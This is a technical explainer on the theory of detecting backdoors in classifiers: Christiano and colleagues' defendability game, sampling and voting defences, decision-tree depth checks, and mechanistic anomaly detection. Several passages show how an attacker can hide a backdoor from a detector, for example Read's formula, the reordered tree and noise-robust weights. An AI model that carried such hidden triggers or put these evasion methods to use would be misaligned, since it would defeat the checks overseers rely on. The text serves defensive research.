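Q_f′(h) = P(h) exp(−m|h − f′|) / C_f′,

where C_f′ is the sum of P(h) exp(−m|h − f′|) over all h in the class and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution, with distance in the place of energy and m in the place of inverse temperature. A larger m keeps h closer to f′. The number m also behaves like a sample size, because h agrees with f′ on m random inputs with probability (1 − |h − f′|)ᵐ, which is close to exp(−m|h − f′|) when the distance is small.

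When f* is valid, this strategy fails exactly when h(x′) differs from f(x′). On heads, f′ is f, so the defender wrongly rejects if h disagrees with f at x′. On tails, the defender wrongly accepts if h agrees with f* at x*, which happens exactly when h disagrees with f there, because f* and f give opposite answers at x*.

The attacker can influence the draw only by moving its centre from f to f*, and this has a limited effect. For any h, the distances |h − f| and |h − f*| differ by at most |f − f*|, by the triangle inequality, and |f − f*| is at most ε. Replacing f with f* therefore changes each term exp(−m|h − f|) by a factor of at most exp(mε). The sum C changes by at most the same factor, since each of its terms does. The probability of h is a term divided by the sum, so

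Q_f*(h) ≤ exp(2mε) Q_f(h) for every h.

It follows that the probability of drawing an h that is wrong at x* is at most exp(2mε) times what it would be with f at the centre. This holds for every input, including one that the attacker has built f* around. With f at the centre, the attacker has no influence at all, and x* is simply a random input from D. The average probability that h is wrong there equals the average distance between h and f. So the strategy fails with probability at most

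exp(2mε) × E|h − f|, where h is drawn from Q_f.

Raising m keeps h closer to f, which reduces the average distance. But it also increases exp(2mε), because a more concentrated distribution depends more on its exact centre. If m is far above 1/ε, h will usually be f* itself or a function that shares its trigger.

How small the average distance can be depends on the prior. The function t ln(1/t) is concave, and Jensen's inequality, applied to t = exp(−m|h − f|), gives

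E|h − f| ≤ (1/m) ln(1/C_f).

C_f is at least the probability that a function drawn from the prior agrees with f on m random inputs. The prior must therefore make such agreement reasonably likely, whichever f the attacker chose. This is possible because, by Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d gives m inputs at most (em/d)ᵈ different labellings when m is at least d. One suitable prior spreads its probability over these labellings as evenly as possible, in the sense of maximum entropy. With this prior, the average distance is at most (d/m) ln(em/d) for every f in the class.

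Another prior, which is easier to describe, gives a bound of the same order. To sample from it, the defender draws m inputs from D, lists every labelling that functions in the class give them, picks one labelling at random and takes any function in the class that produces it. Christiano and colleagues find it surprising that either prior works against the worst-case f, because the attacker need not choose f according to the prior.

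With d at 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the maximum-entropy prior gives these limits:

| m | exp(2mε) | Average distance from f, at most | Failure rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.22 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 500,000 | 2.72 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.39 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 2,000,000 | 54.6 | 0.4% | 23.5% |

Of these values, 500,000 is the best. The factor exp(2mε) applies only on tails, because on heads the centre is f itself. Averaging the two cases lowers the limit from 3.9 to about 2.7 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for voting.

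Setting m to 1/ε turns exp(2mε) into the constant e², which leads to the general result. For every ε up to 1/(2d), the strategy wins with probability at least

1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))),

where O stands for at most a fixed multiple. This is the same as the bound for voting except for the logarithm.

The appendix contains a few slips in these formulas. It gives the factor as exp(mε) in several places where its proof yields exp(2mε). In a comparison with ordinary learning, it gives the optimal error rate as order m/d instead of d/m. Its theorem for the two priors described above states the bound only on average over f, but the proof covers every f.

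Christiano and colleagues also prove that a sharper estimate of the average distance can't remove the logarithm. For any d and m, with m at least 2d, they use a very large class of functions, all roughly δ apart. Each alternative to f is less likely to be drawn than f by a factor of only about exp(−mδ), and there are so many alternatives that together they outweigh f unless mδ is at least of order d log(1/δ). The average distance is then at least of order (d/m) log(m/d). They compare this to learning from m examples when a fixed share of the labels are wrong, so some uncertainty always remains.

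A better prior can greatly improve the guarantee. Suppose the bank knows that the honest classifier is one of 1,000 candidates, while the attacker may still use any function in the class for f*. If the prior gives each candidate the same probability, the average distance is at most (ln 1,000)/m, or about 6.9/m, regardless of the VC dimension. If m is 500,000 and ε is one in a million, the failure rate is at most 0.004 per cent.

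The defender can also measure how well the method works on the function it received. It draws several functions from Q_f′ and estimates their average distance from f′. The same argument as before shows that the average distance around f is at most

exp(2mε) × (average distance around f′ + ε).

Applying the factor exp(2mε) again gives a bound on the failure rate. If m is 100,000, ε is one in a million and the functions drawn differ from f′ on 0.1 per cent of inputs on average, the defender fails with probability at most 0.15 per cent. This bound doesn't depend on the VC dimension, which makes it useful for neural networks, where bounds based on the VC dimension are weak.

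### Which defence could work in practice

Neither defence is feasible in its exact form, because voting requires the graph of all labellings and the random draw requires a distribution over the whole class. Christiano and colleagues expect the random draw to be easier to approximate, partly because it needs only one function. With voting, the number of votes has to grow in proportion to log(1/(dε)), and each vote requires learning the function again, which meant 2,000 rounds of learning in the running example.

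The defender also doesn't have to find a neighbour of f′ from scratch. They could add random Gaussian noise to the weights of f′ and run the altered network on the suspicious input. Researchers have used such noise to prove that particular trained networks will perform well on new data. The defender could also fit a simple distribution to Q_f′ by variational inference, a standard method for approximating distributions that are too complicated to sample from directly. Adding noise to the weights resembles the run-time defence of Goldwasser and colleagues, which disturbs the input instead of the function.

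The theorem does not cover these approximations. Its guarantee depends on how often two functions disagree, whereas the effect of noise in the weights depends on how the network stores its function. The size of a change to a weight does not determine how many answers change. An attacker who knows the method could look for weights in which the backdoor survives the noise, for instance by storing many copies of it. The bound exp(2mε) rules out this kind of evasion for the exact draw, because it holds for every valid f*.

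Christiano and colleagues also hope that approximations of the random draw will be more mechanistic than relearning, meaning that they use how the network computes its answer. Relearning keeps only the labels of f′, while a disturbed copy still contains most of the original computation. The defence might also flag odd answers that were already present in f, because Q_f barely changes when f changes slightly. Rejecting f on such an input counts as a false alarm in the game, but it could be useful where there is no clean original to compare with.

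## Polynomial-time defence and its relation to learning

The voting defence is too slow to use because its predictor lists every labelling that the class allows. Many classes have much faster learners, and Christiano and colleagues asked what a defender can achieve with one of these or with any other polynomial-time method.

### Efficient defendability

A function class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every permitted failure rate δ and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Functions in the class must also have descriptions of polynomial length, so that the defender can read them in polynomial time.

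Without the limit on ε, almost no class would qualify, because even a defender with unlimited time loses a share of rounds that grows with ε. For a class of VC dimension 1,000, no defender can guarantee a 99 per cent win rate unless ε is below about 1 in 50,000. A lower ε makes the defender's task easier because it restricts the attacker more.

An inverse polynomial is a natural limit for ε. If descriptions are R bits long, the class has at most 2ᴿ functions. Shattering d inputs takes 2ᵈ functions, so the VC dimension is at most R. The voting defence therefore wins with probability 1 − δ whenever ε is at most δ/(15R), which is an inverse polynomial because R is a polynomial. With unlimited time, a defender could thus defend every class with polynomial-length descriptions in this sense, so only the time limit can exclude such a class.

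The time limit does not depend on ε. Even against an attacker who can change only one input in 2ⁿ, the defender may not take 2ⁿ steps, which would be enough to run the function on every possible input. But the definition accepts a polynomial of any degree, so a class could qualify even if its defence worked only against attackers who change at most one input in n⁵⁰.

### Putting a fast learner into the vote

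Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable (Corollary 5.2). The defence uses the vote from the previous section, with a polynomial-time learner in place of the one-inclusion graph.

The defender sets both the learner's error limit η and its failure limit γ to δ/12. Suppose first that every label comes from f. With probability at least 1 − δ/12, the learner returns a hypothesis that errs on at most a δ/12 fraction of inputs. The hypothesis therefore disagrees with f on a fresh input with probability at most δ/12 + δ/12 = δ/6.

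Let M be the number of examples the learner needs at these settings, which is at most a polynomial in n and 1/δ. If the coin lands tails, the labels come from f*, and a batch may include an input on which f* and f disagree. As before, the defender wants the probability of this to be at most 1/5, which holds if Mε ≤ 1/5. In the unlimited-time version, the defender knew ε and chose the batch size accordingly. Here the learner determines the batch size, so ε must be at most 1/(5M). The definition allows this requirement because 5M is bounded by a polynomial.

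The rest of the proof carries over, with δ/6 in place of d/m. On heads, more than half of the r votes are wrong with probability at most δ/3. On tails, the defender fails with probability at most 2δ/3 + exp(−r/200). Averaging the two gives

failure rate ≤ δ/2 + ½exp(−r/200).

With more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, the exponential is below δ and the total is below δ.

A PAC learner also has the advantage of returning a whole function, whereas the graph method predicts the label of one input and has to start again for the next. The defender can therefore train the r hypotheses once, when the model arrives, and use their vote on every later input. The guarantee for any single input is the same, but errors on different inputs are no longer independent, because an unlucky set of hypotheses will keep making the same mistakes.

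### What the defence costs for a simple class

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, introduces PAC learning with the class of conjunctions. A conjunction is a checklist in which each item requires some fact to be true or to be false. Suppose the bank records 20 yes/no facts about each applicant, such as whether the applicant has a job or has missed a payment. The classifier approves an applicant who meets every requirement on its list.

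With n facts there are 2n possible requirements, and the standard learner starts with all of them on its list. For each approved applicant, it strikes out every requirement the applicant fails, since the true checklist cannot include it. It ignores refused applicants. If the labels are correct, the learner never strikes out a true requirement, so its only possible mistake is to refuse an applicant whom f would approve.

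The number of examples follows from a short argument. A surplus requirement does damage only through applicants whom f approves and who fail that requirement. Call it harmful if they make up more than a fraction η/(2n) of all applicants. Each example then removes it with at least that probability, so it survives m examples with probability at most exp(−mη/(2n)). There are at most 2n harmful requirements, and the probability that any of them survives is at most γ if

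m ≥ (2n/η)(ln 2n + ln(1/γ)).

If none survives, the remaining surplus requirements cause a total error of at most 2n × η/(2n) = η.

Suppose n is 20 and the bank accepts a failure rate δ of 0.1. Then η and γ are both 1/120, and the formula gives 4,800 × (3.69 + 4.79), or about 41,000 examples per vote. The number of votes must exceed 200 ln 10, so the defender needs 461. The guarantee holds for ε up to 1/(5 × 40,687), which is about 5 in a million. The table shows how these requirements grow.

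| Facts (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Examples per vote | Votes | Examples in total | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 40,687 | 461 | 19 million | 4.9 in a million |
| 20 | 0.01 | 517,390 | 922 | 477 million | 0.39 in a million |
| 100 | 0.1 | 242,060 | 461 | 112 million | 0.83 in a million |

Going from 20 facts to 100 increases the computation about sixfold, although the number of possible checklists rises from 3.5 billion to about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A defender could try every checklist one by one with 20 facts, but not with 100.

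ε has to be so small because a single wrong label can badly distort the learner's hypothesis. Suppose the backdoored classifier approves an applicant who fails three true requirements. If this applicant is among the examples, the learner drops all three requirements, and its hypothesis will approve the same applicant later. A vote based on that batch would fail to detect the trigger.

The textbook formula overstates the number of examples the learner needs. The learner's final list always agrees with its examples, so the general bound for such learners applies, which depends only on the number of functions in the class. Under that bound, 3,212 examples per vote are enough instead of 40,687, which raises the largest ε to about 62 in a million. A defender with unlimited time could use the graph method, which guarantees the same 90 per cent win rate for ε up to about 333 in a million because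 the class has VC dimension 20.

### A class that can be defended but not learned

The converse of Corollary 5.2 is false. Theorem 5.3 gives a class that a defender can protect in polynomial time although no polynomial-time algorithm can learn it. The theorem is set in the random oracle model, in which every program can look up strings in the same table, which assigns each string a fixed random bit.

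The class has one function for each n-bit key K. Its value at x is the table's bit for the string K followed by x. No two functions use the same entry, so the class consists of 2ⁿ independent random functions, each with an n-bit description.

For n = 20, that makes about a million functions on about a million inputs. If D is uniform, two of these functions disagree on about half of the inputs, as two long series of coin tosses would. With overwhelming probability, even the closest of the roughly 550 billion pairs disagrees on more than 49 per cent of inputs. An attacker limited to a small ε therefore has no valid f*, and a defender who accepts everything wins every round.

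The attacker can do slightly better by choosing D. The million functions very probably produce all 65,536 possible labellings of any 16 inputs picked in advance. The attacker can use these inputs as the shattered set of the previous section, putting probability ε on each of 15 of them and the rest on the last. This gives a valid move with probability 15ε, which is negligible when ε is small.

The proof by Christiano and colleagues first sets aside every input with probability above ε, because no valid f* can change the answer there. A defender who accepts everything loses only when the coin lands tails, which is half of all rounds. To beat this defender in more than a fraction δ of rounds, the attacker needs the remaining inputs to carry more than 2δ of the probability. Two functions with different keys disagree on about half of that remaining probability, and by Hoeffding's inequality the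 chance that they disagree on a fraction ε or less is below exp(2 − δ/ε). There are fewer than 2²ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of keys, so for n = 20, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the chance that any pair disagrees on a fraction ε or less is at most about 10⁻³¹.

This argument assumes that D is fixed before the coin tosses, but in the game the attacker can read the table before choosing D. A longer counting argument also covers that case. A function is a neighbour of f if it disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. If f has fewer than 16n neighbours, the inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with f make up at most a fraction 16nε of inputs drawn from D, and the attacker has a valid move only if the trigger is one of those inputs.

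If f has at least 16n neighbours, take any 16n of them. At least three quarters of these neighbours agree with f on an input drawn from D, with probability at least 1 − 4ε. With overwhelming probability over the random table, every choice of f and 16n other functions has fewer than 9n inputs with this much agreement. D therefore puts probability at least 1 − 4ε on fewer than 9n inputs. Those rare enough to serve as triggers have probability at most ε each, so their total probability is at most 9nε. In both cases the attacker has a valid move with probability at most 16nε, and the defender who accepts everything wins at least 1 − 8nε of rounds.

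Learning the class is hard only because finding the key takes a lot of computing time. When n is 20, forty random examples are enough to identify the key. A wrong key matches each label with probability one half, so the chance that any wrong key matches all forty is about one in a million.

Christiano and colleagues prove by counting hypotheses that learning a random function takes too long. An algorithm that runs for 1.5ⁿ steps can write at most 1.5ⁿ bits, or about 3,300 bits when n is 20, so it has at most about 2³³⁰⁰ possible outputs. A fixed hypothesis agrees with a random function on at least three quarters of the 2²⁰ inputs with probability at most exp(−131,072), so it is unlikely that any of the possible outputs does.

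The count leaves out hypotheses that look up entries in the table. One of these, the function f with its key written in, is a perfect answer. But the learner needs the key to output it, and can test a key only by looking up its entries and comparing them with the examples. In 3,300 steps the learner can test at most 0.3 per cent of the million keys, and this share shrinks towards zero as n grows.

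### Adding backdoors that exist

The defender wins in this class because there are no backdoors to detect. Christiano and colleagues find that unsatisfying and extend the class so that the attacker can always insert one. Each function in the new class is built from a random function g from the old class, a special input z and a bit y. It returns y at z and agrees with g everywhere else. Its description lists g, z and y separately.

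If D is uniform, the attacker can now insert a backdoor at any trigger x*. It keeps g, moves the special input to x* and sets y to the opposite of f(x*). The resulting function differs from f on at most two inputs, x* and the old special input, so it is valid whenever ε is at least 2/2ⁿ.

The defender compares x′ with the special input in the description and rejects if they match. An honest random input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. On tails, a valid f* must use the same g as f, because a different one would change about half of the answers. The two functions can disagree at x* only if x* is the special input of one of them. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, x* is the special input of f. Otherwise x* is the special input of f*, and the defender rejects. The defender therefore wins with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, as in the indicator game.

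An uneven D calls for the same precaution as in that game. The defender can draw 100 examples and reject only if x′ is the special input and is not among them. Common special inputs nearly always appear in the examples, and the false alarm rate stays below 0.4 per cent whatever D is. With ε at one in a million, a valid trigger appears among the 100 examples in at most one in 10,000 rounds, so the precaution rarely makes the defender miss a trigger.

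Special-casing one input doesn't make the random functions easier to learn. The defence needs a single comparison and at most a few examples, while every learner for the class takes exponential time. So a polynomial-time defender can sometimes do better than the defence by learning in Corollary 5.2.

Even so, the example is weak evidence about realistic functions. It works because the class forces the attacker to record the exception in a fixed place, where the defender knows to look. An attacker who could write the same function as an arbitrary circuit would not have to do this. Christiano and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived.

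The other weakness is the random oracle, a table that real programs don't have. One can avoid it by generating the table at random once and making it part of the definition of the class. The proof still works, but the table has 2²ⁿ entries. That is about 137 gigabytes for n = 20 and more than 10⁶⁰ entries for n = 100. No one could evaluate these functions in polynomial time, so they are poor models of programs a user could run.

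### Two open questions

Conjecture 5.4 would remove the table. Under this conjecture, if one-way functions exist, then some class of polynomial-time functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The natural candidate is a class of pseudorandom functions, which anyone with the key can compute quickly but whose outputs look random to an efficient observer without it. Cryptographers know how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function.

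Half of the conjecture follows immediately. A class of pseudorandom functions is not efficiently learnable, because a learner who could predict such a function on new inputs could also tell it from a truly random one. Defendability is harder to prove because pseudorandomness only guarantees how a function looks to an observer when someone else picks the key at random. The attacker in the game picks both keys and can search for an unusual pair, and the definition of pseudorandomness allows two keys to produce nearly the same function.

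A pseudorandom function with this defect is easy to construct from any other pseudorandom function, by adding n bits to the key that specify one input and flipping the output at that input. An observer without the key has almost no chance of querying that input, so the outputs still look random. But two keys that differ only in the added bits give functions that disagree on just two inputs, and the attacker can use these functions as f and f*. Here a defender can find the exception by reading the key, as in the special-cased class, but in other cases it might be harder to find. A proof of the conjecture has to rule out such close pairs or show how to detect them. Christiano and colleagues think that adapting the argument for random functions might not be too hard.

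Even with a proof, the class would be artificial. Christiano and colleagues consider it a central challenge to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. In Question 7.1 they propose a candidate, asking whether Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable under reasonable assumptions about which computations are hard. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. With a depth limit of 3 log₂ n, for example, a circuit with n = 1,000 inputs can have about 30 layers of gates. Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth compute the same functions as Boolean formulas of polynomial size.

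No efficient algorithm can learn this class if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. A number's cube modulo N is the remainder when its cube is divided by N, and the primes are chosen so that different numbers below N have different cubes modulo N. Cubing a number modulo N is easy, but cryptographers believe that reversing the operation is infeasible without the primes. As a toy example, let N be 55. The cube of 7 is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13, so the cube root of 13 modulo 55 is 7. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out that raising 13 to the 27th power modulo 55 gives 7.

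The hard functions return one bit of the cube root of their input, using a secret exponent like the 27. An example consists of a number and a bit of its cube root. Anyone can produce such examples without the primes by choosing the root first and cubing it, so a learner could have made them itself. A learner that succeeded on every bit would therefore be computing cube roots without the primes. To keep the circuits shallow, the standard construction supplies the powers y, y², y⁴ and so on as part of the input, so the circuit only has to multiply some of them together. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* traces hardness results of this type to a paper by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant.

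The same assumption limits what Corollary 5.2 guarantees for neural networks. A network can imitate AND, OR and NOT gates, so networks with polynomially many units and logarithmically many layers include all of these circuits. If cube roots are hard, no efficient algorithm can PAC learn such networks, and the corollary gives no guarantee for them as a class. A defender may still do well on a particular network if training reliably learns functions like it, since the vote is about as good as the learner it uses.

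Hardness of learning does not settle Question 7.1, because the secret exponent is hidden from a learner, who sees only examples, but is written into the circuit that the defender holds. For the answer to be no, the attacker must be able to hide the change to f in a circuit that the defender can read. The proof that general circuits are not defendable uses obfuscation to do this, and it would apply here too if the obfuscated circuits could be made shallow enough. To show that the answer is yes, someone has to find a defence that uses the circuit itself, since relearning from examples is too slow in general.

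Both questions appear to be open. A brief search of preprints from January 2025 to October 2026 found no answer to either. Kaneko's 2026 work cites Corollary 5.2 and the theorem on general circuits, but its attackers act only through training labels and can install only learnable rules, so it does not apply to classes that are defendable and hard to learn.

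## Decision trees and defences that read the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues found that detection is also faster than learning for decision trees, a more natural class. A decision tree checks the bits of its input one at a time, and the value of each bit determines which one it checks next. The bank's tree might first check whether an applicant has a job, then check missed payments for those who do and savings for those who don't. A tree stops when it reaches a leaf, which holds the output, 0 or 1. Its size is its number of leaves.

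Theorem 6.1 covers decision trees of polynomial size and assumes that D is uniform, so the n bits are independent fair coin tosses. The attacker still chooses f and f*, but no longer chooses D.

### Rejecting inputs that reach a deep leaf

The depth of an input x in a tree is the number of different bits that the tree reads before x reaches its leaf. If the depth is k, an input reaches the same leaf exactly when it agrees with x on these k bits. Such inputs make up a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs, so few inputs reach any particular deep leaf.

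The defender evaluates f′ on x′, counts the bits that the tree reads, and rejects if

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s,

where s is the largest size that the class allows. For 1,000 leaves and a failure rate δ of 0.05, δ/s is 1 in 20,000. A leaf at depth 14 receives 1 input in 16,384, and a leaf at depth 15 receives 1 in 32,768, so the defender rejects at depth 15 or more.

The defender has to count the distinct bits that f reads. If it also counted repeated reads, the attacker could choose an f that reads the first bit 15 times before doing anything else. This would add only 28 leaves, which no input ever reaches, but the defender would reject every honest input.

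Suppose the coin lands heads. The tree f has at most 1,000 leaves, and each leaf at depth 15 or more receives at most 1 input in 32,768. Together these leaves receive at most 3.1 per cent of inputs, which limits the false alarm rate for a tree of any shape. In any tree with 1,000 leaves, the average depth of a random input is below 10.

On tails, let k be the depth of the trigger x* in f, and k* its depth in f*. Consider the inputs that share the trigger's leaf in both trees. Any input that agrees with x* on all the bits that the two trees read is among them. There are at most k + k* such bits, so these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−(k + k*)) of the total. On every one of them f returns f(x*) and f* returns f*(x*), and these outputs differ if f* is valid. The two functions therefore disagree on all of these inputs, and a valid f* may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε. Hence

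2^(−(k + k*)) ≤ ε.

The theorem requires ε to be below (δ/s)², which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ here. Since 2⁻²⁸ is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, k + k* must be at least 29. If k is at most 14, then k* is at least 15 and the defender rejects. The referee draws x* at random after the attacker has fixed f, so k is 15 or more with probability at most 3.1 per cent, the same as the false alarm rate. The defender therefore wins at least 96.9 per cent of rounds, and the same argument gives at least 1 − δ for any s and δ.

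The cut-off can't be any higher. If an attacker simply adds questions to the trigger's path in f until hardly any input matches, the trigger ends up at a leaf of depth 29 or more, which is easy to spot. But suppose that f returns 1 if bits 1 to 14 are all 1 and 0 otherwise, and that the trigger has a 1 in each of its first 29 positions. The attacker can then hide the backdoor better with a tree that reads bits 15 to 29 first, returns 0 if they are all 1, and switches to f's questions as soon as it reads a 0. This tree has 226 leaves and disagrees with f on one input in 2²⁹, and the trigger's leaf is at depth 15.

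### What the defence costs

The defender evaluates one tree on one input and draws no examples, while a learner has to do far more. For example, if every applicant answers the same nine questions and the labels at the tree's 512 leaves are arbitrary, the label at one leaf gives no information about the others, so a learner can only guess at leaves it has not seen. For an average error of 5 per cent, it needs examples from at least 461 leaves. The voting defence would repeat the learning 600 times for δ = 0.05. Christiano and colleagues note that their strategy is not directly comparable to a learner, since it never calls the example oracle. But if a call takes about as long as evaluating a tree, the strategy is substantially faster than any possible learner for the class.

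In return, the depth rule requires a tighter restriction on the attacker. With 100 input bits, trees of 1,000 leaves compute fewer than 2⁹⁶²⁰ functions, so their VC dimension is below 9,620. By voting, a defender with unlimited time could then win 95 per cent of rounds for ε up to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 140 times the depth rule's limit. Below the depth rule's limit, an attacker with fewer than 29 input bits has no valid move, since changing even one answer exceeds ε.

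The proof also depends on the bits being independent, because otherwise reading another bit may not halve the share of matching inputs. Suppose two bits nearly always have opposite values. Let f return the first bit, and let f* return the opposite of the second. Both trees have depth 1, and they disagree only on the rare inputs where the two bits are equal, so f* may be valid even though the trigger's leaf is shallow in both trees. This shows that the inequality above fails for a general D, although this pair alone would not win the game for the attacker, because the referee would almost never draw such an input as the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast defences exist for other classes of functions that are constant on large regions of inputs, perhaps even when D is not uniform.

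### Learning a tree by asking questions

A polynomial-time defender can also protect decision trees by learning them, so they do not fully separate defence from learning. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is still open whether polynomial-size trees can be learned efficiently from uniform random examples alone. They can be learned efficiently with membership queries, in which the learner asks for the function's value at inputs it chooses. The defender has the description of f′, so it can answer these queries by running the tree.

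The standard method builds on a 1989 algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. A parity function computes whether the number of 1s among a chosen set of bits is odd. If the outputs are written as 1 and −1, any tree with s leaves equals a weighted sum of parities, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most s. A learner can therefore ignore every parity whose weight is below η/s in absolute value, which leaves at most s²/η parities, and still err on at most a fraction η of inputs.

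To find them, the learner groups the parities by which of the first few bits they include. It estimates each group's total squared weight by averaging over random pairs of inputs that agree on all the later bits and are independent on the earlier ones. It then drops the groups whose total is too small to contain a large weight, and splits each remaining group by whether its parities include the next bit.

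The two inputs in a pair are related, but each is uniformly distributed on its own, so f and f* disagree on it with probability at most ε. A batch of q queries therefore includes a disagreement with probability at most qε, even if the queries depend on one another. If ε is at most 1/(5q), the vote works as it does with random examples. This bound would not hold for a learner that queried inputs close to x′, since the attacker sees the trigger before choosing f* and can put all the disagreements near it.

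Estimating the squared weights by sampling takes on the order of (s/η)⁴ queries. With 1,000 leaves and η = δ/12, that is about 3 × 10²¹ queries, and ε would have to be below about 10⁻²². A better learner could use fewer queries and allow a larger ε, but the depth rule needs only one evaluation and ε below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

### Mechanistic defences and Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the way f′ computes its answer on the given input. The depth rule is an example, since it runs the tree only on x′ and looks only at the leaf that x′ reaches. Its success leads them to suspect that other classes are also easier to defend than to learn.

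A similar rule for Boolean formulas would check the two bits that each AND or OR gate receives on x′. The defender would work out how often a random input gives that gate the same two bits, and would reject x′ if this is very rare for any gate. This would catch a crude backdoor that compares the input with x* bit by bit, because the last AND gate in the comparison almost never receives two 1s on a random input.

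Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this rule. Write ab for "a AND b", and ∨ for OR. The original function is f = xₙxₙ₋₁, and the backdoored one is

f* = (…((x₁ ∨ xₙx₂)x₂ ∨ xₙx₃)x₃ ∨ … ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁)xₙ₋₁.

For n = 4, f is x₄x₃ and f* is ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃. Multiplying out the inner bracket gives x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂, so

f* = (x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃ = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃ = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃.

The term x₄x₂x₃ disappears because x₄x₃ is 1 whenever x₄x₂x₃ is 1. The result differs from f only on the input (x₁,x₂,x₃,x₄) = (1,1,1,0). On this trigger, the six gates of f* receive the following patterns.

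| Gate | Pattern on the trigger | Share of random inputs with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1: x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| 2: x₁ OR gate 1 | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| 3: gate 2 AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| 4: x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5: gate 3 OR gate 4 | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| 6: gate 5 AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

Nothing here looks unusual, and the same is true of longer formulas. For every n, each gate in f* receives each of its four possible patterns with probability at least 1/8 on a random input. This holds even at n = 100, where f* has 294 gates and differs from f on only one input in 2¹⁰⁰.

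The formula does this by giving each gate two possible sources for a 1. When xₙ is 1, as it is for half of all inputs, the gates pass on 1s from xₙ. On the trigger, xₙ is 0 and the 1s come from the unbroken run x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. A gate receives the same bits in both cases, so the source of a 1 cannot be identified from the gate's inputs.

Read's example uses one trigger, whereas the referee in the game draws the trigger at random, but the attacker can hide a backdoor in the same way for half of all triggers. If the trigger has a 0 in a position before the last two, the attacker negates that bit throughout f*, which leaves the frequencies unchanged. This covers every trigger that ends in 1, 0. The last two bits play the same role in f, so exchanging them covers the triggers that end in 0, 1. A defender who rejects only patterns rarer than 1/8 therefore wins at most 75 per cent of rounds.

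Looking at all the gates together doesn't solve the problem. The gates of f* read every bit of the input, so each input produces a different combined pattern, and the trigger's is no rarer than any other.

Read's example rules out checking each gate separately in the formula as written, but not other mechanistic defences. Multiplying out the formula gives x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁, where the first term exposes the backdoor. That term is 1 on the trigger, but on a random input it is 1 with probability 2^(−(n−1)), or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ for n = 100. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a defence for formulas might rewrite the formula first. A decision tree needs no rewriting, because each leaf already corresponds to one term, the conjunction of the answers that lead to it, and every input satisfies exactly one of these terms.

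Finding a rewriting that is both fast and reliable is difficult. Multiplying out works for Read's formula because nearly all the terms cancel, but (x₁ ∨ x₂)(x₃ ∨ x₄)…(x₉₉ ∨ x₁₀₀), which has only 99 gates, expands into 2⁵⁰ terms, about 10¹⁵. A defender would have to settle for a partial rewriting, and an attacker who knows the method can look for a formula that still hides the backdoor after that rewriting. It is an open question (Question 7.1) whether any efficient defence works for all polynomial-size formulas.

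### Explaining a function instead of sampling it

Read's formula also suggests a different test. On a random input, f* returns 1 about a quarter of the time, nearly always because xₙ and xₙ₋₁ are both 1. The trigger is the only input on which f* returns 1 for another reason. A defender with an explanation of the function's usual behaviour could check whether it also accounts for the output on x′. The Alignment Research Center calls the general problem mechanistic anomaly detection.

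Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on the preliminary problem of finding such explanations and measuring how good they are. *Competing with sampling* proposes a standard called the matching sampling principle. If you estimate a network's average output by running the network on N random inputs, the squared error is about the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, for every architecture there is an algorithm that does at least as well in the same time, given the weights and a short explanation of the network's structure, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble those it has tried. The full statement requires this on average over a range of related questions, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

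"Mechanistic" has a narrower meaning in this work than in the 2024 paper. The Center has no formal definition, but it requires the estimate to follow by deduction from the network's structure. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm should answer 100/2ⁿ, counting those 100 inputs without extending the result to others. The voting defence and Kaneko's method of relearning the trigger rule both fail this test because they infer f(x′) from other examples.

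The Center is interested in this standard because of rare events. If a network gives a harmful answer only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, the probability of harm is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a harmful answer by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. An algorithm given the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total.

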